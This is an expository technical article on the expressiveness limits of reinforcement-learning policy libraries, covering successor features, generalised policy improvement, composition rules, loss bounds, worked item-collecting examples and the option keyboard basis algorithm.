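# Expressiveness limits of policy libraries: when the intended behaviour lies outside what the available policies can compose

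## What a policy library is and how an intention can fall outside it

A policy library is a fixed set of trained behaviours that a system can select from or combine when a new request arrives. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training a new behaviour from scratch takes a long time and requires someone to write a reward function, a formula that scores each step. With a library, the user instead states a request, often as a list of weights, and the system meets it using the behaviours it already has. Researchers have built such libraries for grid worlds, simulated robots and language models.

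Some requests fall only slightly outside what a policy library can express. Imagine a self-driving car trained to cover ground quickly, to save energy and to keep to the middle of the lane, with a weight for each behaviour. A passenger asks it to drive fast but never make anyone brace. The system has no weight for bracing, because people brace when the acceleration changes abruptly, and the car's reward takes no account of that. The closest it can offer is a high weight on speed with some weight on saving energy, since a car that saves energy brakes less often. The passenger has no way of knowing about this substitution. On most trips they get roughly the ride they wanted, but when a van pulls out, the car brakes late and hard, and everyone has to brace.

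### The basic quantities

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, its speed and the traffic around it. An action is what the system does next. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Each action earns a reward, a number that scores the step. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later, and the return is the discounted total:

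$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. A system that has these values can do at least as well as $\pi$ by taking the highest-valued action in every state.

All of this presupposes a single reward. To reuse policies under many rewards, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of measured quantities, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The entries of $\phi$ are the reward features (for the car: distance covered, energy saved, closeness to the lane's centre). The list of weights $w$ is the task vector, and it carries the request. Since $w$ stays the same from step to step, it factors out of the long-run sum:

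$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a) \cdot w, \qquad \psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\phi_{t+1} + \gamma\phi_{t+2} + \dots \mid S_t = s, A_t = a\right]$$

The quantities in $\psi$ are the successor features, the expected discounted totals of the reward features under a given policy. The system stores how much distance and energy each policy is expected to accumulate, and weights these totals only when a request comes in. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, give the example of a walk to work with a length of 4, three-star coffee and five-star food. For a commuter who weights distance at −1.5 and coffee at 1 and ignores food, the route is worth −6 + 3 = −3. On a hungry day, the commuter also weights food at 1 and can revalue the same route at 2 without learning anything new about it.

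Generalised policy improvement (GPI) then turns these evaluations into behaviour:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot w$$

GPI computes the value of each available action as if the library policy best suited to the request would take over afterwards. It takes the action with the highest value and repeats the calculation in the next state. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact values, the resulting policy does at least as well as every policy in the library, from every state. In the commuting example, the library holds three routes: one through café A, one through café B, and one through a park and then both cafés. When distance has weight −1.5 and coffee and food each have weight 1, a commuter following GPI takes the direct road to café A and changes there to the road that goes on to café B. This route visits both cafés and skips the park, which none of the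 stored routes does.

### How systems combine policies

GPI is a composition rule, a procedure that turns library policies and a request into one new policy, called the composite policy. A library's expressible set under a rule is the set of all policies the rule can produce from that library. The same library has a different expressible set under each rule.

Some systems only select a policy from the library. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train six policies that strike different balances between teachers with conflicting preferences, and each person then picks the policy that serves them best. The system can express only those six policies, not any balance between them. Five other rules allow more than selection.

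Weighting rewards means combining goals first and then finding behaviour for the combined goal, as GPI does with successor features. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2021) argue for this over blending the behaviours themselves. They give the example of a robot that can grasp an object in two ways. Both ways serve the same purpose, but a mixture of the two movements can easily drop the object.

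Switching hands control to one library policy at a time. In the version that Peng, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *MCP*, call the additive model, the composite's action probabilities are a weighted sum,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_i w_i(s)\, \pi_i(a \mid s),$$

with weights that add up to 1. To act, the system draws one policy according to the weights and then draws an action from that policy. The behaviour can become elaborate over time, but each single action is one that some library policy prescribes.

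A third rule averages value functions. *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) takes the mean of the action values learned for separate tasks and uses it as if it were the value of doing all the tasks together. This mean is too high wherever the tasks conflict, because each value was computed on the assumption that the robot would pursue only one task.

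Multiplying action probabilities favours actions that every policy finds acceptable:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)} \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)^{w_i(s)}$$

Here $Z$ rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to 1. Multiplying the probabilities is often equivalent to averaging the values. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2018) point out in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* that the two methods produce the same composite if each policy chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets how random the choice is. They match because the exponential turns sums into products. Robotics researchers now apply a similar rule to diffusion policies, which generate a movement by gradually removing noise. *Compose Your Policies!* (2025) describes a method that takes a weighted average of the denoising directions of several pretrained policies.

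Parameter averaging combines policies through their network parameters rather than their behaviours or goals. Rewarded Soups, for example, trains one copy of a model for each objective and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), the merged model can do poorly on every objective when the copies have drifted far apart. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) classes merging as an interpolation heuristic because it does not optimise for the balance that the user requested.

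The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Peng and colleagues pre-trained simulated characters on walking and turning, froze the resulting skills, and trained only the weights for each new task. When a two-legged character had to hold a heading, multiplication scored 0.976 and the additive model 0.918. When a simulated T-Rex had to dribble a ball to a target, multiplication scored 0.781 and the additive model 0.070. Each rule had its own pre-trained skills, so the gap reflects the skills as well as the rule. Still, dribbling requires balance and ball control at the same time, so a rule that runs one skill at a time ought to do poorly.

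### Where "span" is exact and where it is an analogy

The reward span is the set of all weighted sums of the reward features, which is their span in the usual linear algebra sense. With $d$ features, it has at most $d$ dimensions.

People also use "span" more loosely to describe a library's policies. Barreto and colleagues note that the action GPI selects can differ from the action of every policy in the library. In an invented example of this, the car comes up behind a lorry and can overtake, stay behind or turn off. One library policy was trained only to cover distance and another only to save energy. The middle columns give each action's successor features, as distance and energy saved, depending on which policy the car follows afterwards.

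| Action now | Distance policy drives on | Energy policy drives on | Best total at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake | 10, 0 | 1, 7 | 10 |
| Stay behind | 7, 1 | 0, 10 | 10 |
| Turn off | 8, 6 | 1, 8 | 14 |

On its own, the distance policy overtakes, because that action has the largest value in the distance column, 10. The energy policy stays behind, because that action has the largest value in the energy column. With both weights at 1, GPI selects the turn-off action. Alternating between the two policies would never produce that action at this spot.

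So the expressible set under GPI is larger than the set of alternations, and it has no simple linear shape. Doubling every weight changes the reward but not the behaviour. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) writes the GPI composite as a single function of state and task vector. For a fixed library, the expressible set is then all the policies this function produces as the task vector varies. Researchers can test whether that set contains a best policy for every task vector.

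When policies are combined by multiplying their action distributions, and each policy picks its action from a bell curve around some average, the formulas in Peng and colleagues place the composite's average for each joint between the lowest and highest averages in the library. The legs can follow one skill while the arms follow another, but no joint's average push can be stronger than the strongest average push a library policy would give it in that state.

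### Four causes of a miss

The intended behaviour is what the user wants done, whether or not the system can represent it. It can lie outside the expressible set for four reasons, and the right repair depends on the reason.

The passenger's request fails because the intended reward is outside the reward span. A system in this position usually looks for the task vector that fits best, by least squares over stored experience:

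$$\tilde{w} = \arg\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[(r - \phi \cdot w)^2\right]$$

The reward residual, $r - \phi \cdot \tilde{w}$, is the part of the reward that the fit doesn't capture. Because the fit averages over the data, a rare event hardly affects it. If the car brakes violently once in ten thousand steps, a task vector that ignores violent braking can still fit very well, even though the request was specifically about violent braking.

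Barreto and colleagues remark that the linear form is not restrictive in itself, since a designer can always add the desired reward as one more feature. That is correct for a reward somebody thought of before training, but requests to a library come later, when the features are already fixed. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, call the difficulty of choosing features in advance "the curse of φ". More flexible encodings help somewhat. *Finer Behavioral Foundation Models via Auto-Regressive Features and Advantage Weighting* (2024) lets later features depend on the values of earlier ones, so the exactly represented rewards form a curved surface instead of a flat subspace, though the wanted reward can still lie outside it. Even with a feature for abrupt braking, "never" would remain awkward to express, because a weighted sum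 gives each jolt a fixed penalty that enough saved time can outweigh.

A request can also be represented exactly yet have no library policy near it. Hunt and colleagues built "tricky" tasks to show this. In one, a point moving around a plane can earn 1 on the first task in one region, 1 on the second task in another, or 0.75 on both tasks in a third. When a new request weights the two tasks equally, each specialised region is worth 0.5 and the shared region 0.75, so the point should go to the shared region. Neither trained policy goes there, and neither GPI nor averaging the values produced a policy that did. However, when the same team gave a similar task to a simulated four-legged ant, GPI almost always reached the shared region. Theory gives a general upper limit on the loss under GPI, and this limit rises with the distance between the requested task vector and the nearest one in the library.

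In other cases the library is adequate, but the composition rule cannot produce the needed action. Hunt and colleagues also compared composition rules on an 8-by-8 grid, using the same features and trained base policies throughout. When one policy went left and the other right, an agent that averaged their values failed to commit to a direction, while one using GPI picked a side and did well. When one policy went left and the other up, the averaging agent moved diagonally and collected both rewards, which the GPI agent did only inconsistently.

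The tricky tasks also belong under this heading. Hunt and colleagues recovered near-optimal behaviour from the same two policies by learning a correction for how much the policies will disagree in future states. Training a third policy on the mixed reward would also have worked. When either repair is enough, whether we attribute the miss to the library or to the rule that combines its policies depends on which repair takes fewer resources.

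The remaining cause is missing data. GPI needs a value for every action it considers, and a system can't reliably estimate the value of an action it never recorded. In the commuting example, Barreto and colleagues say that the agent would never walk from A to B without the stored route through both cafés. That is true if the agent has values only for the roads on its known routes. With a reliable value for the road from A to B, GPI could consider that road even though no stored route used it.

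*LEVER* (Vitenko, Ibrahim and Amer-Yahia, 2026) makes the restriction explicit. Its system answers written requests from stored policies without any new contact with the environment, and it cannot recover a missing transition. It combines values only for state-action pairs that appear in the records of all the selected policies, so adding a policy to a combination can shrink the set of usable pairs but never enlarge it.

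These causes roughly match an analysis by Di Ventura and colleagues, which bounds the total loss under GPI by three terms: the distance to the nearest trained task vector, the reward residual, and the error in the learned successor features, which limited data make worse. The bound assumes GPI, so it has no term for the composition rule. In their small experiment in a four-room grid world, methods designed to remove one source of error had about the same total error because other sources grew. This is one reason to be careful with claims about coverage, meaning how much of a stated range of requests a library serves well by a stated measure. A library can score well on requests drawn from its own reward span and still fail to serve the passenger.

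### Silent approximation

Silent approximation occurs when a system returns the nearest composite policy without indicating that it differs from the intended behaviour. This can happen without anyone designing it in. GPI takes a maximum over the available actions and policies, and a maximum always exists when these are finite in number. Least squares always finds a best fit, even a worthless one. If the intended reward is entirely uncorrelated with the features, the fit can be a task vector of zeros, which gives every action a value of zero, and the system breaks the tie somehow and acts. The LEVER system returns the candidate with the highest predicted score. Vitenko and colleagues describe that score as a signal for ranking candidates, not an exact estimate of performance, so the top candidate may still be inadequate.

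GPI is guaranteed to do no worse than the best policy in the library, but that policy may itself be poor. The guarantee also holds only under the fitted reward. If the fit dropped the part about bracing, GPI improves on the library at something the passenger did not ask for.

Multiplying policies can also hide disagreement between them. Suppose one policy steers hard left around an obstacle, another steers hard right, and both have the same spread around their average. With equal weights that add up to 1, the composite steers straight ahead with that same spread, so its action probabilities are the same as if both policies had steered straight. $Z$ is small when the policies disagree, but the rule divides by $Z$, which removes this evidence from the composite. The correction that Hunt and colleagues learn is essentially the sum of $\log Z$ over future steps.

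Some warning signs therefore take almost no extra computation to detect. A system that has fitted a task vector can compute the size of the residual from the same data, and one that multiplies probabilities can keep $Z$. Detection is harder when the reward fits and the policies agree but a much better behaviour exists outside the expressible set. Measuring that shortfall requires knowing how much reward the best policy for the request would have earned, which usually means training that policy, and the library was meant to make such training unnecessary.

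## Collecting two kinds of item: the limits of weighted rewards

In an item-collecting task, an agent moves around a space and picks up objects, and each kind of object has its own reward. The list of those rewards is the task vector. Researchers can train a policy from scratch on any of these tasks and measure how far a policy library falls short of that policy. The setting is also simple enough to work out by hand what happens when no task vector describes the intended behaviour, such as picking up one object of each kind.

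### Three collecting experiments

Barreto and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments when they introduced successor features. Their agent starts in one of four connected rooms and has to reach a goal in the farthest one. On the way, it can pick up 12 objects from three classes by passing over them. Reaching the goal always earns a reward of 1. Each task has a random reward between −1 and 1 for each class, so a class worth collecting in one task may be worth avoiding in the next. A new task begins every 20,000 steps, and the agent works through 250 tasks.

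Four features cover every source of reward: one for each object class, which equals 1 when the agent is over an object of that class, and one for the goal. Setting the weights equal to the rewards therefore reproduces every task exactly. The agent learns a policy for each task, stores its successor features, and applies GPI to all the stored policies when the next task begins. Its average return was more than double that of probabilistic policy reuse, a method that sometimes follows an old policy while learning a new one. Policy reuse had about twice the return of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that started afresh on each task. When Barreto and colleagues switched GPI off, their agent still outperformed policy reuse at first, but the two eventually reached the same level, so most of the lasting advantage came from combining policies.

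They also added 15 worthless objects to the rooms and random noise to the features, and performance declined gradually. But the true reward in these tests was still a weighted sum of the true features, so every request stayed within the reward span.

Barreto, Borsa and colleagues (2018), in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement*, moved the task into a simulated 3D room that the agent sees only through first-person images. The room holds five each of televisions, balls, hats and balloons. When the agent picks up an object, another of the same type appears at a random spot. Each episode lasts a minute. The team trained the library on base tasks that each reward a single type, and used those tasks' rewards as the reward features, so they didn't have to design features by hand. The reward span contained every task that gives each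 type a fixed reward.

The agent then faced nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both. It had to learn only the weights, and it performed well almost immediately. Agents without the library needed far more experience to learn each task, in an environment that takes hundreds of millions of steps to solve, though on some tasks they eventually matched or beat the first agent. Another version of the agent used the library and also trained a new policy on each test task. With only positive rewards, the new policy made almost no difference. With negative rewards, GPI selected it more and more often, which makes sense because the base policies had learned to approach objects but not to avoid them.

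In one rerun, Barreto and colleagues did test the agent on tasks outside the reward span. They write a task as four digits, one reward per object type, and this time their base tasks were 1000, 0100, 0011 and 1100. The last is the sum of the first two, so it adds nothing to the span. All four give the third and fourth types equal rewards, so any weighted sum of them does too. The test tasks gave those two types different rewards. They report that transfer got worse in some cases but that the overall effect was not strong.

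The way the weights are fitted helps explain that result. Suppose the third type has a reward of 1, the fourth has a reward of −1, and the agent encounters both equally often. Least squares gives them a shared weight of 0, so the agent ignores both. It still has the correct rewards for the first two types and can get a good score from those.

The third experiment returned to a small world. It comes from *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020), which argues that complex decision problems break down naturally into tasks that unfold in sequence or in parallel. Ten objects, each either coffee or food, lie on a 10-by-10 grid, and a new one appears whenever the agent picks one up. The library contains one policy that seeks coffee and one that seeks food. The team tested the composite of these two policies on tasks ranging from avoiding one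 kind of object to seeking both equally.

When the task was to seek coffee and avoid food, the composite performed reasonably from the first step, although neither library policy had learned to avoid anything. This was possible because the successor features record how much food the coffee-seeking policy picks up by accident, so GPI can choose a step from which the rest of the route crosses less food. But GPI evaluates each step as if the agent will then head for coffee and ignore food, so it can miss a longer detour that would avoid more of it. Q-learning started far lower but eventually overtook the composite. A positive weight on coffee and a negative one on food represent this task exactly, so the remaining gap comes from the library and the composition rule.

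A library can fall short in this way even when its features are ideal. Barreto and colleagues (2018) consider base tasks that penalise each type of object instead of rewarding it. These tasks span the same rewards as before, since a negative weight turns each penalty back into a reward. But the best policy for every base task is to stand still, so GPI has only policies that stand still to draw on, even when a new task rewards collecting objects.

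### How much a poor fit can cost

Barreto and colleagues (2018) also proved an upper limit on the loss, their Proposition 1, which holds for any intended reward, inside the span or outside it. Let $r$ be the intended reward, $\tilde r = \phi \cdot \tilde w$ the fitted reward, and $r_j$ the reward for which library policy $j$ is optimal. Let $Q^*$ be the action values of the best possible policy under $r$, and $Q^\pi$ those of the GPI composite, also under $r$. Then

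$$\|Q^* - Q^\pi\| \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\|r - \tilde r\| + \min_j \|\tilde r - r_j\| + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest absolute difference over all states and actions.

The term $\|r - \tilde r\|$ is the largest reward residual at any point, so it can be large even when the fit is close on average. The term $\min_j \|\tilde r - r_j\|$ is the distance from the fitted reward to the nearest library task, and it is zero if the library contains an optimal policy for the fitted reward. The last term, $\epsilon$, is the largest error in the system's estimates of how well the library policies do under the fitted reward.

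The proof changes the reward one step at a time and adds up the cost. Let $\tilde Q$ stand for values under the fitted reward, with $\tilde Q^*$ for the best policy under that reward. The loss then splits into three parts:

$$Q^* - Q^\pi = (Q^* - \tilde Q^*) + (\tilde Q^* - \tilde Q^\pi) + (\tilde Q^\pi - Q^\pi)$$

The first and last brackets each compare values under two different rewards. If the rewards differ by at most $\delta$ at each step, the return of any policy changes by at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$, and so does the best achievable return. Each of these brackets is therefore at most $\|r - \tilde r\|/(1-\gamma)$, and together they give the first term of the bound.

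The middle bracket is the composite's loss under the fitted reward $\tilde r$. By the GPI guarantee, this loss exceeds that of any library policy by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, a margin that allows for errors in the value estimates. It is therefore enough to bound the loss of the library policy whose own reward, $r_j$, is closest to $\tilde r$. That policy is optimal for $r_j$, and switching from $\tilde r$ to $r_j$ and back changes the value by at most $\|\tilde r - r_j\|/(1-\gamma)$ each way, which gives the second term.

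The bound is very loose. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$, the residual is 0.5 and the other two terms are zero, the bound is $20 \times 0.5 = 10$. The largest possible return, $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$, is also 10, so the bound doesn't rule out losing all of it. Changing $\gamma$ doesn't help, because the bound and the largest return both scale with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Even features that carry no information about the task can give the same guarantee, because a constant reward of 0.5 is within 0.5 of any reward between 0 and 1. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, a tenth of the largest return, the three terms must add up to no more than 0.05.

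The bound also doesn't reflect any benefit from combining policies. By the triangle inequality, its first two terms add up to at least the distance from the intended reward to the nearest library reward, so an agent that skipped the fit and adopted the nearest library task would have a guarantee at least as good. In practice, though, GPI often does much better than any single library policy.

Barreto and colleagues (2018) read the proposition as suggesting that performance should "degrade gracefully" as tasks move away from the span, and they say the mild losses in their rerun agree with it. Much heavier losses would also agree with it. If the third type of object gives a reward of 1 and the fourth gives −1, the best shared weight leaves a residual of 1. With rewards between −1 and 1, the bound is then already as large as the largest possible loss. The experiment is better evidence for graceful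 degradation than the proposition is, but it covers only one kind of misfit, in which the features merge two types of object.

*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) makes the stricter claim that the framework approximates the true action values well only if the reward is linear in the features, which limits its practical use for arbitrary rewards. This is compatible with Proposition 1, whose guarantee holds for every reward but is informative only when the reward is nearly linear.

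### One of each kind

Suppose a user wants the agent to collect one object of each of two kinds, A and B, in an episode that ends after two pick-ups. The intended reward is 1 if the second object differs in kind from the first, and 0 otherwise. As in the four-room experiment, each kind has its own reward feature and the agent knows what it has already picked up, so it has all the information it needs to carry out the request. But a weighted sum of these features gives an A the same reward whether the agent is holding nothing, another A or a B.

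In one layout, the nearest A is 1 step from the start and a second A is 1 step further on. The only B is 3 steps from the start and 3 steps from either A. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step counts for 0.9, and so on. The agent can fill its two places in three ways:

| Order of pick-ups | Return with weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ | Fitted return, both weights 0.5 | Intended return |
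|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | $1.9\,w_A$ | 0.95 | 0 |
| A, then B | $w_A + 0.729\,w_B$ | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| B, then A | $0.59\,w_A + 0.81\,w_B$ | 0.70 | 0.59 |

The agent decides where to go next after collecting the first A. The second A is one step away and worth $w_A$, while the B is three steps away and worth $0.81\,w_B$. The agent goes to the B only if $w_B$ is more than $1/0.81$ (about 1.235) times $w_A$. If B's weight is more than about five times A's, the agent fetches the B first, which also completes the pair.

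In the mirrored layout, where two Bs are nearby and the only A is far away, the agent completes the pair only if $w_A$ is more than 1.235 times $w_B$. No two positive weights satisfy both conditions. A zero or negative weight doesn't help either, because it gives the agent no reason to pick up that kind of object. We have assumed throughout that the agent finds the best policy for its weights, so a larger library or a better composition rule would not change the result.

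The problem remains without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), because the first layout requires $w_B > w_A$ and the mirrored one requires the opposite. Equal weights produce a tie in both layouts, so the agent completes the pair only if it happens to break the tie the right way.

Tuning the weights by hand can make matters worse. Suppose the agent takes two As in the first layout, so the user raises B's weight to 1.3 and leaves A's at 1. The agent now fetches an A and then the B, for a return of 1.95 against 1.90 for two As, which appears to solve the problem. In the mirrored layout, however, the same weights make two Bs worth 2.47 and the mixed pair only 2.03. The agent takes two Bs, and their margin over the mixed pair is wider than with equal weights.

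The table uses weights of 0.5 because they fit the intended reward best by the measure in Proposition 1. Picking up an A or a B should give a reward of 1 if it completes a pair and 0 if it doesn't, so a weight of 0.5 minimises the largest error, leaving a residual of 0.5. If the library has one policy that seeks As and one that seeks Bs, the fitted reward is another 0.5 away from the nearest library task. The bound is then 20, while the actual loss is 0.73.

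In the first layout, the agent earns a fitted return of 0.95, more than any other plan could, but its intended return is 0. An operator who monitors only the fitted return would therefore mistake the worst behaviour for the user for the best available result.

If the user set the weights directly, the system cannot notice the problem, because it has no intended reward from which to compute a residual. If the user instead scored some recorded episodes, the system can check how well its weights predict those scores, but a low mean squared error can be misleading. Suppose the records are balanced, with half of the second pick-ups completing a pair, and the agent picks something up once every 50 steps. Least squares gives each kind a weight of 0.25, since a quarter of all pick-ups earn the reward. The mean squared error over all steps is below 0.004, but it is this low only because nothing happens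 on most steps. The fit explains only about a quarter of the variation in the reward, which would reveal the problem.

Good examples don't correct the fitted weights either. Suppose the user shows the system only successful episodes from the first layout, in which the agent always takes an A and then the B. The agent receives the reward when it picks up the B, so least squares gives B a weight of 1 and A a weight of 0. With those weights, the agent goes after two Bs in the mirrored layout.

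### Adding the missing feature

The designer could represent the intended reward by adding a third reward feature that equals 1 whenever a pick-up completes a pair, then giving it a weight of 1 and the other two a weight of 0. The intended reward would then be inside the span, and the residual would be zero. Letting the weights change with the state, as the option keyboard does, would also work, because the agent could stop valuing As once it had one.

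The new feature solves the problem, but the system can't use it straight away. Its stored successor features contain expected totals only for As and Bs, so someone has to retrain them to include the expected total for pairs under every policy in the library. Barreto and colleagues point out in their original paper that a significant change to the features makes the stored successor features outdated, and that designers should weigh the benefit of better features against the work of constantly updating the successor features.

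In the two layouts above, this retraining would be enough, even with only the A-seeking and B-seeking policies in the library. GPI would step onto the nearest object and then follow the policy that seeks the other kind. In a larger room, the same two policies might complete pairs only by inefficient routes, in which case the designer would also have to train a policy on the new reward. Proposition 1 doesn't distinguish these cases. Adding the feature lowers the residual from 0.5 to 0 but raises the distance to the nearest library task from 0.5 to 1, so the bound stays at 20 until someone trains a policy closer to the new task.

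A designer could try to avoid later repairs by including enough features from the start. Barreto and colleagues' original paper discusses the extreme case, in which every possible transition has its own feature and a weighted sum can represent any reward. But the number of features grows quickly. The 12 objects in the four-room experiment can be present or absent in 4,096 combinations. If we divide the floor into a 10-by-10 grid, four actions in each state make about 1.6 million state-action pairs. The system would need at least one weight for each pair, and learning the reward in one place would not help it predict the reward anywhere else. A short list of features lets the agent learn a new task from little data because it rules out most rewards, but the two-feature list also rules out "one of each kind".

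Someone must also notice that the repair is needed. With equal weights, the agent completes the pair whenever the nearest object left after its first pick-up is of the other kind, which will happen often if both kinds are scattered at random. A user who watches a few successful episodes could easily conclude that the agent has understood the request, when it is only taking whatever is closest.

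## The option keyboard: testing whether a set of policies is sufficient

An agent cannot reliably collect one object of each kind with any fixed task vector, but it can if the weights change after the first pick-up. The option keyboard is a composition rule in which a second policy chooses new weights as the state changes, and GPI turns them into actions. Its expressible set is larger than that of GPI with fixed weights. Researchers have worked out which policies a library needs under this rule, and how to test for actions that the library cannot produce.

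### Changing the weights during a task

The name comes from the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, who compared an agent's possible actions to the keys of a piano. In *The Option Keyboard*, Barreto and colleagues treat each library policy as a key and each weighted combination as a chord. The second policy, usually called the meta-policy and written $\omega$, outputs a list of weights for the current state, and the agent then acts by GPI with those weights:

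$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a) \cdot \omega(s)$$

If $\omega$ outputs the task vector in every state, the result is ordinary GPI. In the original version, the weights stay fixed for several steps. Each library policy has an extra "stop" action, and when GPI selects it, the meta-policy chooses the weights again. The meta-policy has to learn from each new reward, but the library stays the same.

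Barreto and colleagues tried this in a 12-by-12 grid where an agent forages for three types of food. One contains a first nutrient, one contains a second and one contains both. The agent's stores of both nutrients shrink at every step, and the reward for eating depends on how full they are. In one version, eating a nutrient gives a positive reward until its store reaches a threshold and a negative reward after that. No single task vector fits the whole episode, because the right weight for that nutrient changes sign when its store crosses the threshold.

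The library held two policies, one for each nutrient. The meta-policy could give each nutrient a positive, negative or zero weight, which makes eight combinations if we exclude zero for both. The number of combinations grows as $3^m$ with $m$ nutrients, so training a policy for each soon becomes impractical. When both nutrients behaved like sugar, an agent that could only switch between the two trained policies did very badly, because both policies keep eating. Adding any one combination with a negative weight improved the agent's performance considerably. A standard Q-learning agent did about as well as the keyboard in this version, but across all versions the keyboard matched or beat it while reusing the same two policies.

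The second experiment used a simulated four-legged robot that had to reach a target, which then jumped to a new place. The team trained three policies to walk in directions 120 degrees apart, and the meta-policy chose a new direction every eight steps. Learning to control the joints directly was difficult because the robot received no reward until it happened to reach a target. Switching between the three trained directions was faster, and combining them was better still. A meta-policy with eight directions learned more slowly than one with four but performed better in the end. The robot mostly used a trained policy's own actions for directions close to that policy's, and combinations for directions in between.

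These experiments show that a small library can be enough to achieve a lot, but Barreto and colleagues chose the two nutrients and three directions by hand. In a more complicated problem, a designer needs a way to tell when the library is large enough.

### A best policy for every weighting

One standard of sufficiency comes from multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies agents with several goals at once. A convex coverage set, as *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines it, contains a policy with the highest weighted total for every possible list of weights. Let $\psi^\pi$, without a state or action, stand for the feature totals that policy $\pi$ is expected to collect from the start of an episode. The set then consists of the totals that win for at least one task vector:

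$$\text{CCS} = \{\psi^\pi \mid \exists\, w \;\text{such that}\; \psi^\pi \cdot w \ge \psi^{\pi'} \cdot w \;\text{for all}\; \pi'\}$$

We can picture each policy as a point whose coordinates are its feature totals. A task vector gives a direction, and the best policy for that task is the point farthest in that direction. The convex coverage set therefore contains the corners of the cloud of points. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this set is a subset of the Pareto frontier, which consists of the policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. The convex coverage set can therefore leave out trade-offs on the frontier that are not optimal under any weighting of the objectives.

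The number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of reward features. Suppose an agent walks a corridor with 10 junctions and takes one of two objects at each, and each of the 20 objects has its own feature. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to walk the corridor, and each is the only best one for the task vector that gives a weight of 1 to the objects it collects and 0 to the rest. With $d$ features arranged like this, the set contains $2^{d/2}$ policies. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports a similar problem in a test world with two to nine objectives, where one older algorithm needed exponentially more policies to cover the possibilities as objectives were added.

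But a library doesn't always have to store the whole convex coverage set. In the corridor, GPI can produce all 1,024 walks from a single stored policy, because a choice at one junction has no effect on the later ones. The size of that set is the number of different behaviours users might want, which can be far larger than the number of policies a composition rule needs to produce them.

### Building a library that is large enough

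In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Lucas Alegre and colleagues set out to find a library no larger than the convex coverage set from which the keyboard can reproduce every policy in it. Their algorithm, the Option Keyboard Basis, works as follows:

1. Train one library policy, for example on equal weights for all features.
2. Train a meta-policy that receives both the state and the task vector, using a selected list of task vectors called corner weights. Measure the feature totals it achieves, compute the new corner weights, and repeat until no new ones appear.
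3. For each corner weight, test whether the keyboard can express an optimal policy with the current library.
4. If every corner weight passes, stop and return the library and the meta-policy.
5. Otherwise, train a new library policy on one of the task vectors that failed, remove any policy that is no longer needed, and go back to step 2.

Corner weights make it possible to check infinitely many task vectors with a finite number of tests. Suppose the known policies have feature totals of (8, 2) and (3, 7), and the task vector is $(w, 1-w)$. Their values are $2 + 6w$ and $7 - 4w$, which both equal 5 at $w = 0.5$. The corner weights are this crossing point and the two extremes, $w = 0$ and $w = 1$. An undiscovered policy with totals of (6, 6) would be worth 6 for every $w$. It would beat both known policies when $w$ is between 0.25 and about 0.67, and its lead would be largest at the crossing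 point.

In general, if there is no gap between the best known value and the true optimal value at any corner weight, there is none at any other weight. Between two neighbouring corners, one known policy is the best throughout, so the best known value is a straight line. The true optimal value is the highest of many straight lines, so it can bend upwards but not downwards. The gap is therefore largest at one of the two corners.

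Step 3 relies on Proposition 4.1, which says that the keyboard can express an optimal policy only if, in every state, some weights make GPI select an optimal action. These weights don't have to resemble the task vector. Checking this directly would require the optimal action values, which the system doesn't have, so Alegre and colleagues derive a test that uses the meta-policy's own values. Let $V^\omega(s)$ be the expected return under reward $r$ when the agent follows the trained meta-policy from state $s$. The advantage of an action is the amount the agent gains by taking it once and then returning to the meta-policy:

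$$A^\omega_r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^\omega(s')\right] - V^\omega(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. By Theorem 4.2, if the meta-policy has converged and some action still has a positive advantage in some state, the keyboard cannot express that action in that state and cannot represent an optimal policy for $r$. This is because a converged meta-policy selects the best action that any weights can produce in each state, so if another action would do better, no weights can produce it. Conversely, if the values are exact and no action in any state has a positive advantage, the policy is optimal.

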